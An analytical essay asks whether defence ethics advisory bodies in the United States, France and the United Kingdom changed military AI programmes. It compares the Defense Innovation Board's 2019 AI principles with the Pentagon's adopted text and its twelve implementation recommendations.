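# Have defence ethics advisory bodies changed military AI programmes?

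## The advisory bodies, and what would count as influence

A defence ethics advisory body is a group that a defence ministry appoints to advise it on the moral questions that new weapons, software and medical techniques raise for armed forces. The ministry is free to ignore its advice. Such bodies became more common from the late 2010s, as ministries began to plan for wide use of artificial intelligence (AI). Ministers have asked them about autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and about software that helps commanders choose targets. They have also asked about human enhancement, which is the use of drugs, devices or procedures to raise a healthy soldier's abilities above normal.

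Three bodies have left the fullest public record: the Defense Innovation Board in the United States, the Comité d'éthique de la défense in France (below, the French committee) and the AI Ethics Advisory Panel of the UK Ministry of Defence. Each has given advice that its ministry praised or adopted in some form. The question here is whether anyone bought, tested or used a system differently as a result.

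### Three bodies

The American body was set up to advise on innovation and organisation rather than ethics. Ashton Carter, then Secretary of Defense, announced it in 2016 and appointed Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, to chair it. Its first topics included iterative product development and cloud computing, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Seek Innovation, Organizational Strategies Through New Advisory Board*. Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016), the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary approved up to 15 members, who needed a record in leading large organisations, bringing new technology into them or developing technology concepts. The qualifications did not include ethics, law or philosophy.

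In July 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board to consult widely and propose principles for military AI. Schmidt gave the work to the board's science and technology subcommittee, and Heather Roff, an outside expert, helped with the research and writing. In October 2019 the board recommended five principles and issued a long supporting paper, *AI Principles*.

The Pentagon closely controlled how the board operated. A department official, the Designated Federal Officer, called each meeting, approved the agenda, had to attend throughout and could end the meeting. Candidates for membership passed a review by the general counsel's office before their names went to the Secretary, according to the Department of Defense's *Membership Balance Plan*. The board lapsed after two years unless the department renewed it. Its advice had no legal force beyond the provision that the Secretary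 "may act upon" it.

Later charters kept this pattern but changed some of the limits. Under the Department of Defense's *Charter Defense Innovation Board* (2020), the board could have 20 members, distinguished academics could qualify, and it could not advise on individual procurements. Lloyd Austin, who became Secretary in 2021, paused the board along with the Pentagon's other panels, and it later resumed, according to Inside Defense's *Defense Innovation Board membership includes Thornberry, Roper, Gordon*. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the board to merge with the older Defense Science Board, as the department, now also called the Department of War, announced in *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026). The successor may have 40 members. Under the department's *Charter Science, Technology, and Innovation Board* (2026), it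 works only on specific written tasks from the Secretary, the Deputy Secretary or the under secretary for research and engineering, so it cannot raise a subject that none of them has assigned.

France set up its advisory body specifically for ethics. Florence Parly, then armed forces minister, announced it in April 2019 together with the ministry's AI strategy, and created it that July by a ministerial order, the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019). The minister appoints all 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once, but eight are nominated from inside the ministry: four by the chief of the defence staff, two by the head of the procurement agency and two by the secretary-general for administration. The president must not currently work for the ministry, and the vice-president is a general officer. Bernard Pêcheur, a retired senior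 member of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), became president in 2020 and still held the post in December 2025.

The French defence ethics committee includes both outsiders and people with a stake in the programmes. The first membership list, the Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense*, includes a professor of neurology, a scholar of cyberspace and the president of a banking group. It also includes an air force colonel then in charge of capability development on the air staff, and two armaments specialists from the procurement agency. Both specialists were still on the committee in 2025, according to a later edition of the list. They know which recommendations a programme manager could carry out, but they also have careers in the organisation they advise.

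On paper the French committee has the widest powers of the three. Its members may see any classified information that their work requires, subject to the usual clearance rules. The committee may hear any witness, and its president may open a subject without a request. It may not take up pending litigation or questions directly tied to the conduct of operations. It meets in private and delivers its opinions to the minister, who decides whether to publish them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), Pêcheur told a parliamentary committee that the ethics committee had delivered seven opinions, all of them public.

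The British panel is by far the lightest arrangement. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 2021 with a few pages of terms of reference. It advised the Permanent Secretary, the ministry's most senior civil servant, who was responsible for the advice ministers received on AI ethics and also chaired the panel. The ministry says the Second Permanent Secretary now chairs it. Four other senior officials sit on the panel, including the chief scientific adviser, and outside experts join by invitation only. The ministry expects about two hours a quarter from each member. A unit of ministry officials prepares the briefing and chooses the evidence that members see. Members may not disclose details of the discussions. The original terms ruled out publishing the minutes, but the ministry has since put minutes on its website.

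None of these bodies can stop, delay or amend a programme.

### From an opinion to a fielded system

For advice to alter a weapon, several groups of officials have to pass it along, and each of them can drop it.

An advisory body first issues an opinion (in French, *avis*), which is formal written advice. A minister or ministry may then adopt it, which means officially making the advice its own policy. A minister can adopt a principle quickly, but it reaches the rest of the ministry only if someone rewrites the documents staff work from, such as doctrine, the written guidance armed forces use to plan and fight. For example, a principle of human control has to become an instruction about which officer approves a strike and what that officer must check first.

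Procurement, the buying of equipment and services, uses different documents. The Defense Innovation Board's supporting paper gives a simplified account of the American process as it stood in 2019, when the Pentagon was already designing a separate path for software. A military user first writes down a need. Officials decide whether it calls for a new system, compare the alternatives and plan development and testing. By this stage, in the board's account, the people running an AI project need to know where its data will come from and which actions the system may and may not take. Three formal decisions follow. Milestone A ends the analysis and lets the department mature the technology, often with competing prototypes. Milestone B authorises full engineering development and usually marks the formal start of the programme. Milestone C allows production and limited deployment to begin. Before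 Milestone B, the department issues a request for proposals, which invites firms to bid. To bind a supplier, an ethical principle has to appear in that request, or in the contract that follows, as a requirement that the supplier must meet and can charge for.

Test and evaluation covers the trials and analysis by which a military decides whether a system works and is safe to field. The board's glossary defines testing as measuring a system's characteristics under identified conditions, and evaluation as a reasoned judgment of the risk that the measurements imply. Developmental tests check the system against its specification, while operational tests have the kind of people who will use the system try it out. A principle can also be lost unnoticed at this stage, because testers have no basis for failing a system as unreliable unless someone has turned "reliable" into a maximum error rate in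 a stated setting. Fielding is the last stage, when operational units receive the system and use it.

In a separate legal weapons review, lawyers examine whether international law would forbid the use of a weapon that a state intends to acquire or use. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties, including France and the United Kingdom, to determine this for every new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol and requires reviews under its own directives. Reviewers ask, among other things, whether a weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. The Defense Innovation Board explained that they ask the same about weapons with AI functions. Pentagon officials may waive a special policy review of autonomous weapons when operational need is urgent, but they may not waive the legal review.

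The review is the only binding stage on the route. Unlike ethics advisers, its lawyers can block a weapon, so when a ministry drops or redesigns a system, the law is often the more likely cause. Software that only ranks targets for a human may not count as a weapon, which leaves a gap in the review that advisers might fill. Pêcheur told the French deputies that the committee had recommended adapting these legality checks to AI in weapon systems and operations.

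The founding texts mostly limit the three bodies to general advice. The American board could not advise on individual procurements. The British panel deals in principles, policies and frameworks. The French committee cannot discuss the conduct of operations, although Parly told its members that capability development and the doctrine for new systems would be at the heart of their work. If the bodies have influenced programmes, most of that influence will therefore be indirect, through advice that changes a general rule, which then changes a contract. Searching contracts for the board's name would miss this influence, and counting rules without checking whether they changed contracts would overstate it.

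### Why a ministry asks for advice it can ignore

One explanation for why ministries seek ethics advice is that they want to make better decisions. The other is that they want legitimation, which means using advice to make a decision already taken look acceptable or, more loosely, borrowing the advisers' good name. Both explanations have a long history in the study of how governments use experts.

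In a 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, the American sociologist Carol Weiss described seven ways research can be used in policymaking. In the problem-solving model, officials facing a decision obtain the knowledge they lack and choose accordingly. In the political model, they have already taken a position and use research to argue for it. In the tactical model, officials point to a study under way to show concern, gain time or deflect criticism, and the findings hardly matter. In the enlightenment model, concepts from research gradually enter official thinking over years, until people frame problems differently without being able to say where the framing came from. Weiss thought this was probably the most common.

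Christina Boswell, a political scientist, took the argument further in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of migration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. She distinguished the instrumental use of knowledge, which is roughly Weiss's problem-solving, from two symbolic uses. An organisation may use expertise to substantiate a particular position against its opponents, or to legitimise itself, since outsiders trust it more when they can see that it has expert knowledge. An organisation seeking legitimacy therefore has reason to advertise that it consults experts but little reason to care what they write.

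Writers on technology companies and AI came to a similar suspicion, which they called "ethics washing". Ben Wagner's essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argued that firms and governments turn to voluntary ethics where they might otherwise face binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger gave an insider's account in 2019, after sitting on the European Commission's expert group on AI. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons. By his account, other members objected to the phrase, and the published guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead of prohibitions. Elettra Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) responded to the wider suspicion by arguing that the abuse of ethical language is a poor reason to give up ethical reasoning. Her point also applies to defence, where an opinion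 is not empty just because a ministry benefits from it.

There is a good case that ministries consult these bodies in order to learn. Few ministries employ enough people who understand machine learning, and it is cheaper to find a fault in a plan before signing a contract than after. France gave its ethicists classified files, the right to summon any witness and the freedom to pick their own subjects, which a government that wanted only a seal of approval would not obviously do. Parly (2020), in *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, told the committee's members that she expected real freedom of tone and thought from them. The Pentagon drew about 25 organisations into a working group that met 13 times while the Defense Innovation Board prepared its principles, which is a lot of staff time for an exercise meant only for show. Advice given in private also cannot persuade outsiders.

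The case for legitimation starts with the ministries' control over these bodies. The ministry picks the members and, depending on the country, also sets the agenda, chairs the meeting or decides on publication. Officials have been fairly open about wanting more than guidance. The British terms of reference include demonstrating the ministry's values internationally and keeping the trust of industry partners, alongside guiding innovation. In the speech where she promised freedom, Parly also restated that France would never let a fully autonomous machine make a life-and-death decision, which left the committee little to settle on the best-known question in its field. She added that the debate would help the ministry respond to attacks on military AI, which she said had already begun. The American board assured readers that its principles were not designed "to restrict the Department's capabilities".

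The British rules on disclosure come close to Boswell's pattern. The ministry published the experts' names but planned not to publish their discussions, so the public would know that it took advice but not what the advice was. The ministry may also have simply wanted the experts to speak candidly, and the later release of minutes is some evidence against the more suspicious reading.

Both motives are very likely present in every case. When Pêcheur explained the French committee's purpose to parliament, he mentioned giving the authorities options, informing citizens and helping the armed forces to keep their operational superiority while preserving their values. Even a minister who adopts a principle for show may end up bound by it, because opposition politicians, journalists and the ministry's own lawyers can quote it back. So it seems more useful to ask what happened to particular decisions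 than what the ministry privately wanted.

### Five tests

A fact helps to show whether a ministry uses advice to decide ("guidance") or to defend what it would have done anyway ("cover") only if the fact is more likely under one explanation than the other. The measure is the ratio P(E | guidance) / P(E | cover), where E is the fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine times in ten either kind of ministry would adopt a principle that required no changes. The ratio is 1, so adoption leaves the odds unchanged. If a ministry seeking guidance would accept a six-month delay on its advisers' recommendation four times in ten, and one seeking cover one time in ten, the ratio is 4, and an accepted delay moves even odds to four to one in favour of guidance. No one knows the real probabilities, but the example shows why adopting principles, which ministries advertise most, is weak evidence of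 guidance.

Advice has direct influence on a decision if the decision comes out differently because of the advice. A decision dated before the advice rules this out, although the advice may still have influenced the details. A later date does not show that the advice came first, because officials can settle a matter informally, ask for advice and then announce the decision. The date that matters is when the ministry stopped considering alternatives, which outsiders seldom know.

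To judge whether an opinion changed the ministry's text, one compares the drafts from before and after it and looks for wording or requirements that only the advisers had proposed. Without the earlier draft, similarity between the opinion and the later text shows little, since the ministry and the advisers may have copied a third document or sat in the same meetings. Matching wording also doesn't show whether anyone's conduct changed.

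Did the ministry sacrifice money, time or capability to follow the advice? Of the five questions, this one probably best separates the explanations because, as in the arithmetic above, a ministry that only wants cover has no reason to sacrifice much for it. But some good advice requires no sacrifice, and some saves money, as when an early trial exposes a system that would have failed later. A real sacrifice is therefore fairly strong evidence of influence, while the lack of one is only weak evidence against influence.

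One test of influence is whether the ministry answered advice that it refused. Officials who use an opinion to think through a decision will have reasons for declining part of it and can write them down, while officials who want an endorsement will quote the parts they like and ignore the rest. None of the three founding texts obliges the ministry to reply, so a reasoned refusal is voluntary and is stronger evidence of influence than a required one would be. The test works only if the advisers disagreed with the ministry, and if they never did, that also needs explaining.

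One test of influence is whether a change outlasts its sponsor. Ministers leave, chairs retire, and an American board's charter expires every two years. A practice that survives a hostile successor has probably become part of manuals, budgets and people's jobs, whereas one that ends with its sponsor was a personal project. Inertia can keep an unused rule on the books, though, so it helps to check whether anyone still applies it. Abolition is also ambiguous, since a new minister may scrap a requirement precisely because it had begun to constrain military programmes.

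These answers are not independent. A ministry that accepts an expensive recommendation is also more likely to explain its refusals, so anyone who multiplied five favourable ratios together would be far too confident.

### An invented case

Suppose a ministry wants a decision support system that ranks possible artillery targets for a human officer. In January the minister tells parliament that the army will buy it. In March the minister asks the ethics committee for an opinion, and in September the committee makes three recommendations. The screen should show the officer the evidence behind each ranking and how old that evidence is. Ordinary crews should try the system in an area full of civilian traffic before the army fields it. The army should never connect it directly to armed drones. The ministry signs the contract in December.

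The committee cannot be credited with the purchase, because the minister announced it two months before consulting the committee. The conditions of the purchase, however, appear to have still been undecided in September. If an army memo from February had already budgeted for the civilian-traffic trial, the committee could not be credited with the trial either. This analysis assumes that no such memo exists.

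The army's draft requirement from the spring was for a ranked list. The signed contract added that the list must show the evidence and its date, in nearly the committee's words. But the winning firm's brochure from the previous year already showed this display as a standard feature, so the product would have been the same without the committee's change.

The trial is different because it costs four million euros and delays fielding by five months, and the artillery branch objected to it in writing. A minister who wanted only a favourable quotation did not need to accept the expense, the delay or the objection.

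The minister rejects the ban on connecting the software to drones and publishes two pages of reasons. He or she argues that enemy jamming could cut the crews out of the control loop at the worst moment, and that any future connection would go through legal review. The reasons may be poor, but they address the committee's argument, which suggests that someone in the ministry had to think about it even though the advice was rejected.

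Two years later a new minister disbands the committee. The testing manual still calls for a trial among civilian traffic, and a naval programme has just paid for one. Nobody seems to have noticed that the next contract omits the clause about on-screen evidence.

So the committee had direct influence on the trial but none on the decision to buy. In November, under attack in parliament, the minister replied that the ethics committee had examined the purchase, although no one had asked the committee whether the army should buy the software at all. This counts as legitimation, and it relied on the same opinion that produced the trial. Whether the committee mattered therefore has to be judged separately for each decision.

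### Secrecy and the missing counterfactual

Documents such as a February memo or a brochure are rarely available in real cases. British panel members are not allowed to describe their discussions, and the French committee deliberates in private. The successor to the American board closed its three-day meeting in Huntsville, Alabama, to the public, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Contracts and test reports are often classified or commercially confidential.

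This secrecy hides both the advice that worked and the advice that failed. A ministry has no wish to publicise a private warning, whether it quietly dropped a bad plan in response or ignored the warning. The published evidence is probably tilted towards agreement, because ministries choose most of what they release. The French practice of publishing every opinion removes part of that tilt, but it does not cover the minister's later reasoning, and the text and reply tests need evidence of that reasoning.

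Even full disclosure would not show whether advice changed a decision, because nobody can observe how the decision would have gone without it. The usual approach is to compare similar countries whose ministries had no such body, but these are poor controls because they share alliances, suppliers and treaty obligations with the countries that had one, and they all read one another's documents. Representatives of partner countries even attended the Pentagon working group that helped the American board with its principles. If one of those countries later produced a similar text, the board might have influenced it, or both might have drawn on the same discussions.

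Ministries also influence their advisers. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials took part in a session to "cross-examine" the Defense Innovation Board's draft principles. The board reported that their comments helped it refine the recommendations so that they would not compromise mission effectiveness. This was sensible, and may well have made the principles easier to apply, but it also means that a close match between the final advice and later policy partly reflects the Pentagon's own input. Advisory bodies may also have a valuable influence that no document records, if officials leave a doubtful feature out of a plan because they expect the committee to object.

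Influence on ideas, where advice changes the terms or questions officials use but no single decision can be traced to it, is the hardest kind to prove. When Weiss interviewed officials in American mental health agencies, many said that research affected their work, but few could connect a particular study with a particular decision. The problem is worse in military AI because academics, companies, campaigners and governments were all using the same vocabulary of human control, bias and reliability in the same years. The Ministry of Defence writes that its panel's expertise "underpinned" the British AI principles. That could be true, but a ministry could also write it to put the panel's name on principles that officials had drafted alone, and "underpinned" is too vague to check with the timing, text and cost tests. Better evidence would be an unusual term or question that the advisers introduced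 and officials later used where they had no audience to impress, such as in an internal review form. Testimony is most useful from people with nothing to gain from the answer, but few such people have been present when advisers and officials met.

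## Comparing texts: the US Defense Innovation Board and Pentagon policy

In February 2020 Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted AI principles that closely follow those of the Defense Innovation Board. Both versions are public, so readers can see what the Pentagon changed. A 2012 directive on autonomous weapons also shows what the Pentagon required before it consulted the board.

### Project Maven and the request

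Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses algorithms to find objects of interest in drone video. In 2018 some 4,000 employees of Google, a contractor on the project, signed a petition against the work, and the company announced that it would not renew the contract or develop AI for weapons. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, presents the board's study as a consequence of these events. In his account, Pentagon leaders knew they depended on Silicon Valley for talent, feared more resistance and wanted to show that they took ethics seriously.

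The request became public on 11 July 2018, at a board meeting in Mountain View, California. Brendan McCord, head of machine learning at the Pentagon's Silicon Valley outpost, said the department wanted the board's help in developing AI principles by the end of the year, according to C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018). He was presenting the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (Joint AI Center), which the Pentagon had created a month earlier to coordinate its AI work.

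Officials gave more than one motive for the principles. Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, said the demand came from inside the department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy. He also expected published principles to ease the concerns of "partners and potential partners", as Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) reported. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven before taking over the Joint AI Center, said the Pentagon would have written principles "regardless of the angst in the tech industry". At the same press conference, he said that having them when Maven began might have led to a different outcome, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD Adopts AI Ethics Principles*.

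Maven probably explains the timing and the choice of adviser better than it explains the decision to have principles at all. The AI strategy that the Pentagon sent to Congress in June 2018 already committed it to leading in military ethics and AI safety. That summer, in the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress also told the department to develop ethical and legal policies for AI in operations. Some official statement on AI ethics was therefore likely even without the board, so by the test of timing the board can take credit for the principles' content but not for their existence.

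### Fifteen months and a vote

The board missed McCord's deadline and a later one of June 2019. It held two public listening sessions at universities and three expert roundtables, whose participants included winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), retired four-star generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. A classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise tested the draft principles against realistic scenarios. The public submitted almost 200 pages of comments. The Department of Defense's *Public Comments* (2019) lists the International Committee of the Red Cross and an employee of the missile manufacturer Raytheon among the contributors.

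In one of those submissions, the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, called for autonomous systems to switch themselves off if they lost contact with their human operators, according to Klare. The board did not recommend that rule. Its text provides for automated deactivation only when a system shows unintended behaviour, which may not cover a drone that loses its radio link and carries on as programmed.

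The board voted on the AI principles on 31 October 2019 at Georgetown University in Washington. The principles had a half-hour slot after five other votes that morning. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), the discussion "swirled around the 'off switch question'". The minutes also mention technical difficulties, and at least one of the main speakers, the computer scientist Danny Hillis, had dialled in. The members then approved the principles unanimously, along with 12 recommendations for putting them into practice.

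### The two versions

GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the adopted list "just about identical" to the board's. Shanahan said that lawyers had made most of the changes and that the result kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The main differences are these:

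| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" exercise appropriate judgment and remain responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" exercise appropriate judgment "and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
| Equitable | Steps to "avoid unintended bias" that would "inadvertently cause harm to persons" | Steps to "minimize unintended bias" |
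| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems; methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit | "Relevant personnel" understand them; the audit wording stays |
| Reliable | A defined "domain of use"; testing of "safety, security, and robustness" | Defined "uses"; testing of "safety, security, and effectiveness" |
| Governable | Ability to avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown after "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to shut down systems after "unintended behavior" |

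The Pentagon also replaced "should" with "will" in all five principles. This is partly because an adviser can only recommend, but the change turned the board's goals into commitments that critics can quote.

Two of the changes arguably made the principles stronger. The board had asked for an "AI engineering discipline" advanced enough for technical experts to understand the department's systems, which set a standard for the profession as a whole. The Pentagon applied the requirement to each AI capability and to "relevant personnel", which Shanahan pointed out is a wider group than technical experts. It can include the officer using the system, although the department decides who is relevant. The adopted text on bias is also wider in one respect, because it is no longer limited to bias that harms people.

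"Minimize" is weaker than "avoid" but more realistic. The Defense Innovation Board itself observed in its supporting paper that every system has some bias, and that some bias is deliberate, as when designers tune software to find enemy combatants and leave civilians alone. The board kept the word "fairness" out of the principle because the department does not seek fair fights. It expected the principle to matter more for tasks such as choosing whom to promote than for combat.

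Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the "reliable" principle matters more than it appears to. In machine learning, a robust system keeps working when conditions change or when somebody tries to fool it. Suppose a program recognises 95 of every 100 trucks in the desert where engineers collected its training images, but only 50 once snow has fallen. The program is effective in the desert but not robust. The board discussed both kinds of failure in its paper. "Effectiveness" is an established term in Pentagon testing, so the lawyers may only have substituted a familiar word. Still, a programme manager can now satisfy the wording of the principle with good results in the conditions he or she has defined as the system's use.

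### "Responsible"

The adopted principle keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment", which the board had adapted from the 2012 directive. The board's paper defends "appropriate" by citing American diplomats' statement at United Nations talks in 2016 that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. They said the right level depends on what the weapon does, how close civilians are and how the operator interacts with it. This is a reasonable argument for a flexible word in a general policy, but the word has no practical effect until someone sets the level for a given system, and neither version of the principle assigns that task to anyone. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said the word was "open to a lot of interpretations" and worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles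 for using AI in war*.

The board had explained responsibility in layers. Before a war, the people who set requirements for a system and who design, buy and test it are responsible for it. During the fighting, commanders and operators are responsible for how they use it. Afterwards, the department has to hold its members to account for violations, and the United States as a state answers for wrongful acts. The Pentagon removed "outcomes", the word in the principle that best covered this last layer.

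Suppose a commander follows the correct procedure with an image classifier that has passed its tests, but the software labels a bus as a missile launcher and a strike kills the passengers. The adopted text makes the commander responsible for using the software and requires judgment and care, which the commander showed. The board's text would also have made some human being responsible for the deaths. The deletion removed the broader claim that people answer for an AI system's results even when nobody has broken a rule. The lawyers had an obvious reason to object to that claim, since it could be read as blaming officers for things they could not have foreseen. Everyone remains subject to the law of war and military justice, which apply regardless of the principles.

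Replacing "human beings" with "DoD personnel" left out the engineers who work for suppliers. The board had worried about them, noting that the government indemnifies some defence contractors against claims by injured third parties and that this may encourage those contractors to take more risk. However, the Secretary can give orders to the department's staff, while the department can bind a company's employees only through contracts. The narrower wording is therefore easier to enforce, provided that contracts cover the suppliers' engineers.

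### "Governable" and the off switch

The draft the board discussed in October 2019 called for systems able to "disengage or deactivate" if they showed unintended behaviour. Some members thought this left too much to chance, and the board amended the text to mention "human or automated" disengagement, according to Klare. Four months later the Pentagon removed those words, leaving the adopted sentence close to the original draft. Of the differences between the board's version and the Pentagon's, this is the clearest case of the department overruling its advisers.

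It is less clear what the deletion permits. An automatic cut-off alone would have satisfied the board's phrase "human or automated", so the board's text did not require a switch that a human could operate. The adopted text requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, which in practice only a person or an automatic mechanism could do. A design that meets one version will therefore nearly always meet the other. The members who wanted a guaranteed human switch had already lost when the board settled on "or". But the Pentagon's edit removed the principle's only mention of a human, which a tester or critic could have used to argue for a stricter requirement.

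The board explained in a footnote why it did not propose a stricter rule for AI. It said that the military already uses weapons that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a stricter rule "could constrain the Department". A ballistic missile in flight is one example. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a missile's behaviour after launch is narrow and its makers have tested it for decades, while a system that keeps choosing what to do after release may meet conditions that no one foresaw. The board conceded as much in the same footnote, where it called fears of AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable".

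The Pentagon also dropped "escalatory" from the board's phrase "escalatory or other behavior", which left the principle covering the same range of conduct. But the word pointed to a specific danger that the board had taken seriously, that AI systems on opposing sides could react to each other faster than leaders can find a way to de-escalate. The board's paper compared the problem to a stock market crash and suggested equivalents of the "circuit breakers" that halt trading, such as limits on the force a system may use or extra layers of authorisation. An engineer who reads only the adopted principle has no particular reason to test for escalation of this kind.

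### The twelve recommendations

Most of the recommendations name the office that should act. The table compares them with what officials announced in February 2020 and with the next major policy text, a May 2021 memo from the Department of Defense (2021). In the memo, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reaffirmed the principles and ordered a plan for carrying them out.

| Recommendation | Status by May 2021 | Evidence |
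|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the principles official | Carried out | Esper adopted them; Hicks reaffirmed them |
| 2. Create a steering committee under the Deputy Secretary to check AI projects against the principles | Partly carried out | A senior steering group had an ethics subgroup, whose announced job was to write guidance |
| 3. Develop AI engineering as a field | Not mentioned | |
| 4. Train staff at every level in AI | Partly carried out | A pilot course in responsible AI; orders to train a working group and plan a wider workforce |
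| 5. Study AI's effects on deterrence and escalation | Not mentioned | |
| 6. Fund research on reproducible results | Not mentioned | |
| 7. Define reliability benchmarks, including comparisons with humans | Not mentioned | The memo calls for "algorithm confidence metrics" but no benchmarks |
| 8. Improve test and evaluation | Partly carried out | The memo calls for a test framework with real-time monitoring |
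| 9. Sort AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk | Partly carried out | The memo calls for a risk management approach but no such classification |
| 10. Have the Joint AI Center assess implementation | Partly carried out | The memo tells its director to assess and report |
| 11. Start a university research programme on AI safety | Not mentioned | |
| 12. Hold an annual conference on AI safety | Not mentioned | |

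The recommendations that the department took up in these texts mainly concern committees, training, guidance and reporting, while five of the six it did not mention ask for technical work or research. The Pentagon may still have acted on recommendations marked "not mentioned", because a research office can fund a university project, and the Joint AI Center could hold a conference, without a memo from the Deputy Secretary.

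Some of the items that moved forward may also have done so without the board. In December 2019 Congress separately ordered the Pentagon to write an AI education strategy, so more training was likely anyway. The steering group is better evidence of the board's influence, but most large departments would have set up a senior AI committee for their own reasons.

Officials also went further than the board on requirements, which set out what the Pentagon asks suppliers to build. None of the board's 12 recommendations dealt with these, but the 2021 memo called for responsible AI in all applicable requirements, including those approved by the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior military body that decides which military needs justify buying equipment. If staff followed the instruction, the principles would enter a programme at the stage where they could affect a contract.

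The memo gave a working group of colonels and officials of similar rank 150 days, until October 2021, to write the final plan. Hicks signed the plan, the *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, in June 2022, about eight months late. It grouped tasks under the memo's six headings, which run from governance to workforce, and gave each task a lead office. By then the board's five principles were the standard the plan was supposed to serve, but Pentagon officials had devised its structure.

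### What the 2012 directive already required

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, dates from November 2012. Ashton Carter, who later founded the Defense Innovation Board, signed it as Deputy Secretary. Its central rule was that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. For a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, the appropriate level may be a decision to switch it on. The directive required senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but it did not ban them. Journalists often made it sound stricter than it was. Defense One wrote that it gave a human veto power over any action by an autonomous system in combat, and PBS wrote that it required humans to be in control.

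The Pentagon's 2012 directive already contained much of what the board recommended for weapons. It called for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests. It also required designs that would end an attack, or ask the operator for instructions, if the weapon could not finish it in the time the commander intended. Operators were to have an understandable display, "traceable" feedback on the state of the system and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. For weapons, the directive therefore already covered most of the board's "reliable" principle, much of "governable" and the core of "responsible". The board partly acknowledged this when it called the human judgment rule "a standard to continue using".

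The board added questions about data and bias, which the 2012 directive did not address. An auditor following its principles could ask where a system's training data came from, who had documented it and whether the system made more mistakes about some people than others. The board also widened the subject from weapons to all military AI, including decision support systems. This was probably its most useful contribution, because the Pentagon's use of AI was growing in such systems and the directive did not apply to them. But the department had already asked for principles covering AI in general, and the board chose the word "traceable" to match principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had issued in May 2019 with American support.

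Shanahan said in February 2020 that carrying out the principles might mean rewriting the directive, Breaking Defense reported. Hicks issued a new version in January 2023 that kept the human judgment rule almost word for word. It added that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be consistent with the department's AI principles and the 2022 pathway, and it created a working group to help with the senior reviews. But it also loosened one requirement, exempting from senior review some human-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

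The 2012 version was due to expire in November 2022 and the Pentagon had to replace it or let it lapse, so the board did not cause the revision. But the clause on AI principles clearly derives from the board's report, through Esper's adoption and Hicks's memo. It gives officials who review a weapon grounds to ask about bias and data sources, which the earlier text did not. The directive alone cannot show whether they do ask. The board's work seems not to have changed the existing rule on human judgment, which is what most people care about in autonomous weapons.

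### Two readings of a close copy

The Pentagon may have been persuaded by its advisers, since it adopted their text almost whole. It kept all five headings, and a new administration reaffirmed the adopted wording in 2021. The lawyers' removal of "outcomes" is only limited evidence of influence. It could mean that people expected the document to have consequences, but Pentagon lawyers would review almost any policy that the Secretary signs, and they would probably have cut the same word from a text meant only for show.

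The other reading is that the Pentagon could adopt the principles quickly because they required little it was not already willing to do. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019), the board's members said they meant to address only new questions that the department's existing ethics framework might not cover. Officials had helped to refine the draft before the vote. Shanahan explained the broad wording by saying that "the last thing we wanted to do was put handcuffs on the department". Klare (2020), in *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, reported that the budget request for the 2021 fiscal year included $800 million for the Joint AI Center and Project Maven. There was therefore no sign that adoption had slowed the work that provoked the protests. Companies were not bound at first either, since Shanahan planned only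 "non-obligatory language" for contracts.

The second reading fits the adoption itself better. The board's influence should be clearest where it asked for more than current practice, but there is little sign of it there. The adopted text omits "outcomes", "robustness" and the compromise on the off switch. Shanahan attributed the edits to lawyers who wanted language suited to the department, but that hardly answers the board's reasons. Most of what survived with little change was familiar from the 2012 directive or general enough to fit almost any programme.

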